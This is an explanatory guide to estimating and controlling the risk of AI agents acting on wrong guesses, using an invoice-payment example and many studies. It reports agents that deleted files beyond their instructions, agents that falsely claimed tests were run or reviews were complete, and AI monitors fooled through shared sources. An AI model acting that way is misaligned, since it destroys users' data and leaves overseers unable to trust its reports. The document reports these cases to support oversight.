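The researchers had a search return one matching record but a count of two. On average, 36 older models still acted in 54% of runs, but in only 20% when the search listed both records. The newest models they tested (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) opened the second record every time and then never acted. So current models can meet the strict standard, at least when the tools reveal the conflict.

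When money is at stake, the expected-loss rule and the strict standard often agree. If looking something up costs almost nothing, the agent should also look it up under the expected-loss rule. For a €20,000 transfer that might be unrecoverable, a €25 question is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 0.125%. The two approaches differ when the stakes are small or a tool hides part of the evidence. If a search can return only the first match, the strict standard requires the agent to ask every time, even when there is only one record. For an agent that uses such a search to pay 60 suppliers a week, the questions would cost the manager €1,500 a week, so it would be cheaper to replace the search.

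The other objection is that the user may not know the answer. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent should work out what the task requires from both the instruction and the project. In their example, an online checkout keeps timing out and a user asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so retrying them would charge customers twice. The user hasn't seen the logs, and asking him how many retries he wants wouldn't reveal the problem.

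Liu and colleagues examined 100 real conversations between users and agents. In 56, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary, and the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements from the project. The researchers then built 64 tasks in which the user is unaware of some requirements but the project contains evidence for all of them. The success rates of eight leading models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they had only the user's partial instruction. Telling models to treat the instruction as evidence, instead of following it literally, raised the share of requirements they met by 16 to 34 points. Many failures occurred because the agent never opened the record that contained the answer.

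This is a good argument for looking before asking, but a weaker one for inferring instead of asking, because the tasks guarantee that the answer is in the project. Liu and colleagues do let their agents ask when they need to. The argument also works best for requirements that nearly everyone shares. Nobody wants to charge a customer twice, but companies differ in how they treat credit notes. Last month's payments might show which practice the manager follows, but if they don't, an agent that infers her intention is guessing.

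### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both developers publish documents on how their models should behave, which treat asking as a tradeoff. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking the user. If a model can make a safe guess, it should generally do so, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. When working autonomously, it should stay within the scope the user has agreed to and be careful about side effects, especially irreversible ones.

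Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when something is genuinely ambiguous. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, the constitution also tells Claude to look for ways to avoid the wait, such as sending a question and continuing with other work, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic considers a pause most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

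For the invoices, both documents favour settling the credit notes before step 20. But the manager still has to run her trials, because neither document gives a threshold and both describe how the developers want models to behave. Models don't always behave that way, as GPT-5.6's unauthorised deletions showed.

### Gaps that the agent doesn't notice

A rule about when to ask helps only if the agent notices that something is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a study of coding agents with incomplete instructions, treats detecting the gap, getting the missing detail, and using it as three separate skills. In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues estimated that answering the questions agents did ask would raise compliance by only 4.5 percentage points where a constraint was missing or ambiguous.

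Better models don't solve this when the evidence of ambiguity is hidden. When the search returned only the first matching record, with no sign of a second, the three newest models in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* acted in at least 93% of runs. Telling agents to do only what the user's words authorised didn't help. They hesitated about as often when there was one record as when there were two, because they couldn't tell the cases apart. A general instruction to "ask if anything is unclear" has the same weakness.

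An agent may mark an assumption and still not ask about it. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested an agent that turns an engineer's description of a mechanical part into the settings for a design calculation, and marks each setting it has assumed. Letting it ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but also produced 45 questions about descriptions that were already complete. When the researchers limited it to questions about settings marked as assumed, the unnecessary questions stopped. But three tasks that had come out right without this limit went wrong, because the agent didn't ask about assumptions it had marked.

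The paper suggests making the agent resolve certain items before it can finish, though nobody has tested this. For the manager, this would mean a harness that blocks a payment while the credit-note field is empty. The agent wouldn't have to notice the gap, but somebody would have to add the field, so this works only for gaps already on the manager's list.

### Approvals that nobody reads

People who get too many requests stop reading them. This has long been a problem in hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts. Claude Code users' 93% approval rate for permission requests may partly reflect the same habit. Neither figure proves carelessness, since many alerts and requests are harmless, but someone who almost always clicks "yes" will find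 it hard to notice one that isn't.

An unnecessary question therefore takes up the manager's time and makes her less likely to give the next one proper attention. Suppose she reads 90% of requests carefully when she gets five a week and 20% when she gets a hundred. A question about credit notes that would avert a €50 loss if she read it carefully is worth €45 in the first case and €10 in the second, which is less than it costs to ask. An assessor who checks only whether a person approved each payment would miss this drop in attention.

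The wording of the question matters too. A person can answer "Approve payment of €4,000?" without thinking, but "This supplier has an open credit note for €500. Should I pay €3,500 or €4,000?" requires a decision. *ClarEval* (2026), which tests how coding agents handle ambiguous requests, gives a similar example. When told to "organize" a list, the agent GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting it, and if so in ascending or descending order. Another model first asked about the structure of the items, and took three turns to reach the question that mattered.

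## Catch wrong guesses and undo their effects

Questions and approvals won't stop every wrong guess, so the manager also needs ways to find wrong guesses during or after the job and repair their effects. Records of failed runs suggest that agents often have the information they need to spot an error but don't use it.

### Evidence that agents ignored

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at Villanova University published a study of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In most of the runs, the agents were trying to answer research questions by browsing the web, reading files and running code. For each run, they located the earliest error whose consequences lasted until the failure, and looked for anything in the record that could have exposed it.

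In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the error began at a median of 18% of the way through, which would be around step 7 of the 40-step payment job. The failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later, and the longest delay was 126 steps.

In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 32 of these the evidence was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on it in only seven runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence but didn't act on it. In 41 of those, the agent never mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 it acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

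An agent, a tool or a check flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). The agents usually responded by making a new plan or trying again. Four responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agents got stuck again in a slightly different way.

The detection model used earlier treats noticing and correcting as one event, but these runs show that somebody can notice an error without correcting it. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with invented numbers. Suppose a clean run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. If nobody removes errors, even after noticing them, only about 10% of runs last 100 steps. If each step brings a 25% chance that somebody removes the error, about 60% do.

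Going back to an earlier state would have been enough to remove the error in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error came from the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had already spread to information that several agents shared.

#### What the failed runs can't show

The study found that no response removed the error, but it covered only failed runs and counted only errors that lasted until the failure, so it excluded any error that agents had fully repaired. Agents did repair some errors in these runs. Human annotators had previously marked the decisive mistake in each of the 88 runs. In 11 runs, the Villanova team placed the origin of the failure later, mostly because the agents had corrected the marked mistake and then failed because of a different one. The study is therefore good evidence about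 how uncaught errors persist, but it can't show how often agents catch errors.

Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, and the team has not yet had people check a sample of its labels. The origins Claude marked were within one step of the human marks in 59% of the 88 runs, though the two sets of marks weren't measuring quite the same thing. Few runs were long. The median was 9 steps for the 59 runs of one system and 33 for the 29 runs of another, and the team left out the seven longest records. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study provides almost no evidence about undoing a payment.

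Most of the errors also weren't wrong guesses about an unclear instruction. In 40 runs the agent made a bad decision despite having adequate information, and in 25 it made up a fact or a result. Only four runs began with a task description so defective that the agent couldn't have known better. The 72% figure is probably too high for gaps like the credit notes. The record might show that a credit note exists, but if the manager never wrote down the rule for treating it, nothing in the record shows that a full payment is wrong.

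#### Which controls might have helped

For each run, the annotating model also judged which controls would have detected the error and been able to act on it:

| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| A judge that reads evidence the agent didn't use | 70 | 11 |
| Written terms for the task, fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
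| A rule for stopping when progress stalls | 38 | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Restoring a saved state | 1 | 0 |

Nobody reran the agents with these controls in place, so the table lists candidates to test and doesn't measure how well the controls work. Restoring a saved state scores so low because it doesn't detect errors. In 35 runs it would have been enough, but only if something else had found the error first.

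### Failures that people expect to miss

The people who delegate may not be much better at noticing errors. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find 4,367 that described a failure in delegated work. Their resulting taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 kinds of failure. In about a tenth of the reported failures, the agent gave a false account of what it had done. One user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged.

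The team then showed written scenarios of these failures to 73 experienced users. Each user rated five kinds of failure, from 1 to 5, for how serious they were and how easy to notice. The kinds users rated as more serious also tended to be rated as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Users judged it both serious and hard to notice when an agent took a consequential step without asking, bypassed a security control or falsely reported work as done.

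These ratings are opinions about scenarios, and nobody measured what the users would have noticed. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. They may also have rated some failures as serious because they expected to miss them. Users who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than users who only thought it plausible did. Experience may have taught them what to look for, but people can also report only the failures they noticed.

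Memory is also a poor substitute for records. Before seeing the scenarios, only 36 of the 73 users could describe a specific failure, and together they named 14 of the 23 kinds. After seeing them, the users recognised all 23 kinds from experience between them. If the manager asks her clerk in December what the agent got wrong during the year, she will probably hear about only a fraction of it.

### A log of assumptions

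The cheapest procedure is to have the agent write down each value it adopts without confirmation, at the moment it adopts it. For the payment job, the log might look like this:

| Step | Assumption | Basis | What depends on it | Correct before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Don't deduct credit notes | None found | Payments, ledger, confirmations, cash forecast | Step 20 |
| 8 | Include last week's unpaid invoices | Last month's payments | Payments, cash forecast | Step 20 |
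| 8 | "Approved" means one signature | Two older invoices | Which suppliers get paid | Step 20 |

The log can protect the money only if somebody reads it before step 20. It is still useful afterwards because its fourth column lists what to repair.

The log records only the guesses that the agent recognises as guesses. It may miss many others, since the research agents described earlier often showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The manager can catch some of these by giving the log a fixed row for every gap on her list, so that the agent has to state how it treated credit notes, for example, whether or not it saw a problem. The fixed rows won't reveal guesses about gaps that nobody has listed.

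An agent's account of its own work may also be false. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Smyth and others in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the omission. The harness should therefore log whatever it can observe directly, such as which records the agent opened. If the log gives the supplier's record as the basis for a bank account but the agent never opened that record, the entry is wrong.

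### A source mark on every stored fact

A log covers one job, but a guess can be reused in others, so every value in the agent's notes, in the ledger or in a message to another agent carries a source mark. The mark gives the document the value came from, the person who supplied it and when, or the word "assumed". If the accounting system has no field for the mark, it can go in the payment's comment field.

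In the Villanova study, this control was the most direct one in more runs than any other, mostly because it would have rejected facts that agents made up. For example, some agents entered a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" where a tool needed a real key, and the tool reported success.

In another record that Wang and colleagues examined, one agent accepted another's guess as fact. A team of agents was repairing a fault in Matplotlib, a program for drawing charts, where a slider stopped other controls from responding. One agent wrote a test that opened an interactive window, which someone had to operate by hand. Nobody did, and the only output was an unrelated message about fonts. The agent still reported that the problem "has been resolved", though its report ended by saying that the output it described was only an example. The planning agent thanked it for running the test,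 declared the repair tested and finished the task. If the agents had been required to link the word "tested" to a record of an actual test, they would have had no record to link to.

Source marks catch guesses that pass for established facts, such as the "pay in full" note in the invoice agent's memory. They miss guesses based on a real but misleading source, such as the payments from an exceptional month. A source can also go out of date. Wang and colleagues propose that memory should record the version of each source and the conclusions that rest on it, so that when a fact changes, the agent can find everything it has to reconsider. The marks also have to survive summaries, so the harness can store them separately from the text the model rewrites.

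### A check by a reader who did not make the guess

A second reader helps most when it has evidence that the first agent didn't use, which is why the judge ranks first in the Villanova table. The manager could start without AI, by running a report of this week's payments to every supplier with an open credit note. If a supplier is owed €3,500 after its credit note and the list shows €4,000, the error is obvious. This check catches nearly every wrong guess about credit notes, but no other kind.

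Suppliers' monthly statements can reveal gaps that aren't on anybody's list, because each one shows what the supplier believes the company owes, and the supplier never saw the manager's instruction or the agent's notes. But a statement arrives after the payment, and a supplier that isn't eager to return money may not point out an overpayment.

A general checking agent falls somewhere between the two. If it caught 70% of wrong payment lists, as supposed earlier, and nothing else caught any, the chance that a wrong guess about credit notes reached the bank would fall from 8% to 2.4%. A 70% catch rate may be optimistic for errors that look normal, such as paying an approved invoice at face value. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Kraishan in which agents using deliberately faulty tools flagged 91% of explicit errors but only 59% of plausible wrong values.

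Adding reviewers helps less than adding independent sources. In a study by Zanolini, AI monitors approved or blocked payments, and every reliable way to fool them used a source they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%. With 60 correct payments a week, the first rule would block about one every two weeks and the second more than four every week.

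Human readers also need specific evidence. Wang and colleagues describe a controlled study by Dissanayake and others in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular work. One participant in a study by Mittal and colleagues had learned to inspect the full list of changes before accepting them, and no longer relied on the agent's summary. For the clerk, this would mean checking the payments against the invoices and credit notes.

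Even a good checker may not find where an error began. When Rahman and others asked six leading models to find the first mistake in agents' records, the best model succeeded in under a third of cases. A checker that can only tell that a payment list is wrong can still stop the payment, but repairing the error requires the log.

### A fresh look before irreversible actions

Just before step 20, the harness should reread the invoices, supplier records and credit notes and compare them with the payment list. If it only asked the agent whether it was sure, the agent would repeat what it already believes. Rereading the records catches facts that have changed since the agent first read them, such as a supplier's new bank account, and actions aimed at the wrong object. It doesn't catch violations of rules that aren't written in the system.

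In one published run from TheAgentCompany, the simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", then sent its question to a different colleague, Mike Chen, with the greeting "Hi Alex". For the next 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for Alex to reply. Wang and colleagues point out that the name at the top of the conversation was visible the whole time. A simple program that compared the recipient with the intended name would have stopped the message. Restoring the agent's own state afterwards would not have changed the account name back.

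The check must apply to the exact action that follows. If the agent changes an amount after the comparison, the harness has not checked the payment that will be made. The harness should lock the list when the check begins and restart the check if anything on the list changes.

Mittal and colleagues recommend a dry run for important or loosely described tasks, so that users can see the whole workflow before it happens. For the payments, the agent would list the suppliers and amounts without sending anything. The manager should write down roughly what she expects before she looks at the list. A dry run is better at catching mistakes of scale than mistakes about rules. She can see at a glance whether there are sixty payments or six hundred, but she wouldn't notice a €500 overpayment in the weekly total.

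### Backups out of the agent's reach

A dry run might have prevented the loss that a developer described on Reddit in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked Claude Code to do 11 repair jobs on software for analysing stock options, working on copies and leaving the original files alone. The first ten went smoothly. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project. The old copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the computer, in this case the live project. The agent's cleanup script followed them and deleted about 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 48,218 were live.

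The script had a safeguard, but the reports disagree about why it failed. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* says it protected the junctions but not the folders inside them. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* says it guarded against symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but not against junctions. On either account, the agent acted as if everything it could reach from the test folder was a copy. The instruction was clear, so the error was a wrong assumption about the computer, not an instruction gap. The old copy held only 7,332 ordinary files, so a list of 55,550 files to delete would have been hard to overlook.

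Git kept a version history of the project, but it was on the same computer, and the script deleted most of it too. Centrum.cz reports that Git's index still listed 7,221 file paths whose contents could not be recovered. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) points out that a local repository is not an independent backup, because one operation can destroy both the files and their history. The developer admitted to not having properly used GitHub, which would have kept a copy on a remote server.

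William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was luckier in November 2026. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that he asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, Claude had left a message saying it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes from 2023. It had found one wrong page reference but had not yet edited anything. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* describes the loss as a year of constitutional law notes. Baude recovered all the files from the version history in Dropbox, an online storage service.

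In both cases the agent deleted files it should have left alone and told the user about it. The outcomes differed because Dropbox kept the older versions on its own servers, while the developer's older versions were on the disk the agent was cleaning.

#### How much rests on the users' accounts

Almost everything known about the Claude Code deletion comes from the developer's post, which is no longer on Reddit. That includes the instruction to leave the originals alone, the number of files, the 103 seconds and the damage to the version history. TechRadar's first report includes no confirmation from Anthropic.

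Baude published a screenshot of Claude's message, which is some evidence that the deletion happened and that Claude disclosed it. Only Baude's own account supports the recovery from Dropbox and his statement, reported by the Bengali-language newspaper Prothom Alo, that he gave no instruction to reorganise any files. He didn't say which version of Claude he was using, and the cause of the deletion is unknown. Claude apologised in the message for its own "carelessness", but that doesn't explain what went wrong. The evidence for PocketOS's loss is stronger because the company that hosted the database confirmed it.

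There is no particular reason to doubt either man's main claim that files disappeared. But neither account is good enough to show whether a clearer instruction or a different setting would have saved the files.

#### What a backup does and doesn't protect

A backup is safe from the agent only if the agent's login can't delete it. The manager should keep the backup under an account that the agent never uses, and occasionally restore a few records from it to check that it works. Keeping the files in another folder isn't enough, and neither is a synchronised folder without a version history, because synchronising copies deletions as well as edits.

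Backups protect against deletion and overwriting, including kinds that nobody foresaw. They don't reveal a wrong guess, and they copy it along with everything else. If the company keeps four weekly backups and discovers the "pay in full" note after ten weeks, all four contain the note. A backup also can't reverse a payment that has left the bank or unsend a confirmation that a supplier has already read.

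### Fix the guess before its effects

Once somebody finds a wrong guess, the order of the repair matters:

1. Stop the scheduled job so that it can't run again.
2. Remove the guess from the agent's notes and write the correct rule into the instruction.
3. Use the log and the source marks to list everything that relied on the guess.
4. Restore the records that the company controls, and offset what it can't restore, for example by asking the supplier for a refund.
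5. Rerun only the parts that still need doing, and check the result.

An agent restored with the same instruction is likely to make the same guess, as in the 56 failed runs where going back would have repeated the fault. Starting with the fourth step is therefore risky, even though the overpayments are the visible problem.

The manager should also tell the agent exactly what went wrong, because the agent may not recognise the error itself. In CUA-Recovery, a benchmark by Hu and others, agents started on a computer already in one of 2,250 erroneous states. The best score for recognising the error was 44%.

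Rerunning a job can duplicate payments that have already gone through. The bank may have sent the money even though the agent never received confirmation. In UndoBench, a benchmark by Sah and others, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. The usual protection is a unique reference for each payment, which lets the bank recognise a repeat and ignore it. In tests by Jiapeng Li, adding such a reference to every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. The harness should build the reference from the invoice number, because the model may word its request differently the second time, which would change a reference based on the wording.

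A refund can cause a new error. Suppose the supplier returns the €500, but the credit note stays open in the accounting system. The next week the agent, now following the correct rule, deducts the same €500 from a new invoice, and the company underpays. The manager has to settle each overpayment by either a refund or a deduction from the next invoice, then close the credit note immediately.

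## Combine the estimates into a risk assessment

The manager now has estimates of how often her agent guesses wrong, how many jobs a wrong guess affects and what each affected job costs. Risk assessments usually combine likelihood with impact, as IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) does. (IMDA is Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.) For wrong guesses, it helps to split the impact in two, because a small loss that repeats for months can cost more than a large one that happens once:

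expected loss = chance of a wrong guess × jobs affected × loss per affected job

For the credit notes, the calculation goes like this:

1. The agent guesses in 80% of runs and 10% of its guesses are wrong, so 8% of runs contain a wrong guess.
2. With a reproduction number of 0.6, each wrong guess affects 2.5 payment jobs on average.
3. Each affected job costs the company €200 once suppliers have refunded most of the overpayments.

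The expected loss is 0.08 × 2.5 × €200 = €40 for each run in which a supplier has an open credit note. This is slightly too high, because a job already following an old "pay in full" note can't also make a new wrong guess.

To get a yearly figure, the manager multiplies by the number of runs in which the gap comes up. If she keeps the 8% for all five gaps on her list but estimates the other numbers separately, she might get:

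| Gap | Runs a year in which it comes up | Jobs affected by a wrong guess | Loss per job | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit notes | 20 | 2.5 | €200 | €800 |
| Bank account differs from the supplier's record | 2 | 1 | €4,000 | €640 |
| One signature or two | 10 | 2.5 | €50 | €100 |
| Unpaid invoices from last week | 25 | 2.5 | €10 | €50 |
| Confirmations to suppliers | 52 | 2.5 | €0 | €0 |

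A wrong bank account affects only one job here because the unpaid supplier would presumably complain before its next invoice was due. The bank account and the signatures had equal priority scores when she planned her trials. Once she includes money and frequency, the bank account costs more than six times as much as the signatures.

### What the average hides

The €640 a year for wrong bank accounts is an average. In about 85% of years the company will lose nothing, and in most of the others it will lose €4,000. Wrong guesses about credit notes are more like a running cost, since there is an 81% chance of at least one in 20 runs. If the company could easily absorb a loss of a few hundred euros but not one of €4,000, the manager should deal with the bank accounts first, even though their average loss is lower.

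Averages hide more when many companies use the same agent. Suppose 1,000 companies each meet the credit-note gap once, and each company whose agent guesses wrong loses exactly €500 (2.5 jobs at €200). The expected total is €40,000 however the errors are correlated, but the bad outcomes differ enormously:

| How errors occur | Average total loss | Loss exceeded 1 time in 10 | Loss exceeded 1 time in 100 | Average of the worst 1% |
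|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | €40,000 | €46,000 | €50,000 | €52,000 |
| A tenth of errors have a common cause | €40,000 | €42,000 | €49,000 | €410,000 |
| All companies share the guess | €40,000 | €0 | €500,000 | €500,000 |

The figures for bad outcomes are approximate. When all the companies share the guess, there is an 8% chance of losing €500,000 and a 92% chance of losing nothing.

The finance manager needs an estimate of her own company's yearly loss and of how much a single guess could cost in a bad case, such as when a saved note misleads the agent for a year. Such a note would affect about 32 jobs and cost €6,400. She can ignore this table, because what happens at other companies doesn't change these figures.

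The model's developer needs the total across all users, because small losses add up. If 1,000 companies each have 20 runs a year that lose €40 apiece, together they lose €800,000 a year. The developer also needs to know which wrong guesses are the same for everyone, because one change to the model could remove them all.

An insurer that covers all 1,000 companies needs to know about the worst outcomes, and a single cut-off can mislead it. If it looked only at the loss exceeded one time in ten, a guess shared by everyone would appear to cost nothing. If it looked at the loss exceeded one time in 100, it would see almost no difference between independent errors and errors that sometimes have a common cause, because the common cause occurs only 0.8% of the time. The average of the worst 1% of outcomes shows the difference.

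### Which inputs matter most

The manager can find out which estimates deserve more work by changing one at a time and recalculating the €40:

| Input | Favourable value | Estimate | Unfavourable value | Expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs in which the agent guesses | 40% | 80% | 95% | €20 to €48 |
| Share of guesses that are wrong | 2% | 10% | 50% | €8 to €200 |
| Reproduction number | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | €16 to €160 |
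| Loss per affected job | €50 | €200 | €500 | €10 to €100 |
| Share of wrong payment lists that a check stops | 70% | 0% | 0% | €12 to €40 |
| Correlation with other companies | 0 | Unknown | 1 | €40 |

The share of wrong guesses has the widest range, so more trial runs would probably help her most. The reproduction number has the next widest range, but it could easily matter more. If the harness keeps notes all year and a wrong guess affects 32 jobs, the expected loss per run is €512.

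Changing one input at a time understates the uncertainty. If half the agent's guesses were wrong and the reproduction number were 0.9, the expected loss would be €800, twenty times the estimate. Either change alone would raise the expected loss at most fivefold.

The benefit of a check depends on what people do after it finds an error. Suppose a checking agent stops 70% of wrong payment lists, and someone corrects the amounts each time but leaves the note in place. The expected loss falls from €40 to €12. If someone also deletes the note the first time the check finds an error, the loss falls to about €6, because the guess no longer reaches the following week's job. The €6 figure assumes that the check has an independent 70% chance of catching the error each week. If the agent misses the error because it can't see credit notes, it will miss it the next week too, so deleting the note after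 a successful check won't help in those cases.

Correlation doesn't change the manager's €40, but for the insurer of 1,000 companies it raises the average of the worst 1% from €52,000 to €500,000. The correlation may therefore be the most important number to find out.

### Give a range when there is little or no data

Even the numbers the manager has measured are uncertain. If two of twenty trial runs contained a wrong guess, the observed rate would be 10%, but the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 32%. With 2.5 jobs at €200 each, that is an expected loss of €6 to €158 per run. If none of the twenty runs contained a wrong guess, she shouldn't enter zero, because the true rate could be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would mean an expected loss of €70 per run.

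Published lists of risks can't supply the missing probabilities. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, had GPT-4o mini write 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when agents do or assist with 2,078 kinds of office task. Workers from ten occupations found a sample of them plausible. Mistaken actions by agents were the largest group, with 30.6% of the scenarios, but that figure doesn't measure how often such mistakes happen. Records of real incidents are also incomplete. As La Malfa and colleagues point out, they contain only harms that people observed, reported and made public, so they would omit an overpayment that nobody noticed. Both sources are useful for spotting harms that the manager hasn't thought of.

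For an input with no data, she can write down a range that she would be surprised to see the truth fall outside. Suppose her ranges are:

- chance of a wrong guess: 2% to 25%
- jobs affected: 1.5 to 10
- loss per affected job: €50 to €500

Multiplying the three lowest values gives €1.50, and multiplying the three highest gives €1,250. This range is too wide because the three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. Suppose that each input's range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and that the errors in the three inputs are independent. Suppose also that each input follows a lognormal distribution, so an estimate is as likely to be too high by some factor as too low by the same factor. The 90% range for the expected loss is then about €6 to €310, with a median of €43.

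The average over all these possibilities is €88, about twice the middle value, because a loss ten times higher than she thinks would exceed her estimate by €390, while one ten times lower would fall below it by only about €39. An assessor who enters only a best guess for each input will therefore tend to understate the risk.

A wide range is often good enough for a decision. Suppose the report of payments to suppliers with open credit notes costs €10 in clerk time and catches nearly every wrong guess about them. The report is worth running if the expected loss is above €10. The ranges above give about a 90% chance of that, so the manager can introduce the report without knowing whether the expected loss is €30 or €130.

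The insurer may have no evidence on which to base a range for correlation. It can then show the results for several values, as in the table for 1,000 companies, and say that it chose them as assumptions. The assessment should show which numbers came from trials, which from somebody else's study and which from judgement. Otherwise readers will soon mistake an assumed 8% for a measured one, just as an agent's guesses get mistaken for facts.

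### What to record for each gap

A risk register is a list of known risks, with the person responsible for each and what the organisation does about it. For two of the manager's gaps, the entries might be:

| Entry | Credit notes | Bank account differs from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Default guess | Usually deducts them, but pays in full in 8% of runs | Usually pays into the recorded account, but uses the one on the invoice in 8% of runs |
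| Who or what relies on it | Ledger, confirmations, cash forecast, next week's job | The supplier, and later payments if the agent changes the record |
| How someone would notice | Report on suppliers with open credit notes, before payment | Call to the supplier on a number already on file, before payment |
| Can it be undone? | Mostly, through refunds | Often not |
| Who decides | Manager, once, as a written rule | Manager, every time |
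| Expected loss per run | €40 (range €6 to €310) | €320 (range not yet estimated) |
| Tested with | Model, harness, memory setting and date | Model, harness, memory setting and date |

Later users of the agent's work are easy to overlook. In one of IMDA's case studies, Cyber Sierra built agents that fill in security questionnaires by searching earlier answers and policy documents. During development, the agents gave wrong answers because they drew on an old questionnaire whose supporting documents had since expired. The company then recorded each source's version and expiry date so that the agents would use only current sources. For the invoices, the equivalent would be next week's job using an old payment list as an example.

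The entry for noticing should name something that would happen if the guess were wrong. "No complaints" is no use for the credit notes, because a supplier that receives too much has little reason to complain. *Cascading Failures*, a lesson from the software-security company Snyk, gives an invented example in which a drop in alerts is mistaken for success. A planning agent reads a faulty report and concludes that a company's servers are only 3% to 8% busy, when they are actually 30% to 80% busy. Other agents shut servers down, and requests start failing before they reach the parts of the system that would raise an alert. The number of alerts falls, so a monitoring agent reports success. The planning agent saves that result in its memory and shuts down more servers.

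The question "Can it be undone?" applies to the consequences of an action as well as the action itself. Dayos, another of IMDA's case studies, scored every type of IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, including some for access to systems, without an engineer because Dayos considers them low in severity and fully reversible. A reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. If the agent grants access by mistake, Dayos can withdraw it, but can't reverse the disclosure of anything the person read in the meantime.

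The person who decides also has to be able to change something. At PwC Singapore, whose report-writing agents are another case study, the owner of each use is accountable for it, while a central team watches for changes to the model so that users don't have to. A small company may have nobody to do that, so the manager would own every entry. She should at least ask the agent's supplier to tell her before changing the model.

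### When to redo the assessment

Each number in the register depends on particular conditions, so a change usually requires new trials for only some of them:

| Change | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| New model | How often the agent guesses and how often it is wrong, for every gap |
| New harness or standing instructions | How often it asks, guesses or looks things up |
| New memory setting | Number of jobs affected |
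| New checking agent or reviewer | Share of wrong payment lists caught |
| New kinds of supplier or invoice | List of gaps and loss per job |
| An error that somebody finds | Everything for that gap, and whether the cause affects others |

Changing how long an agent keeps its notes can affect the risk more than switching to a new model. If the accounting product starts keeping the agent's notes for a year instead of discarding them after the next job, the expected loss from the credit notes could rise from €40 to €512 per run, even though the agent guesses as accurately as before.

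IMDA also recommends defining what should trigger a review, such as updates to the model or tools, changes in the business, unusual behaviour and new regulations. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, and a full one for a new model or a change in how much the agent may do alone. But a few sentences in a prompt can greatly change how often an agent asks questions, as Pu and colleagues found with their busy executive. After any change to the standing instructions, however minor, the manager should therefore repeat the trials for the gaps where a wrong guess would cost her the most.

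If the agent guesses without telling anyone, waiting to find an error before repeating the trials means repeating them late. Yan and colleagues model how to use past incidents to decide when a human should take over. They assume that the supervisor sees each incident promptly, but acknowledge that a delay could let incidents build up before anyone reacts. If the first sign of an overpayment is a supplier's monthly statement, the agent may already have repeated the error several times. Repeating the trials on a fixed schedule, perhaps every quarter, would limit how long such errors could continue.

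#### Good results that come from the check

A manager who sees a good record may also be tempted to remove the check that produced it. Azevedo calls this problem masking. If the agent gets the payment list right in 92% of runs and a check corrects 70% of the rest, 97.6% of the lists that reach the bank are right. A manager who saw only the bank payments might conclude that the agent had become reliable enough to work unchecked, but without the check the share would fall to 92%. The log should therefore keep the agent's original list as well as the corrected one, and the manager should use the originals to decide how much freedom to give the agent.

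Azevedo also gives a formula for how much of the work someone has to check:

share to check ≥ (target − agent's own success rate) ÷ (agent's own failure rate × share of errors the check catches)

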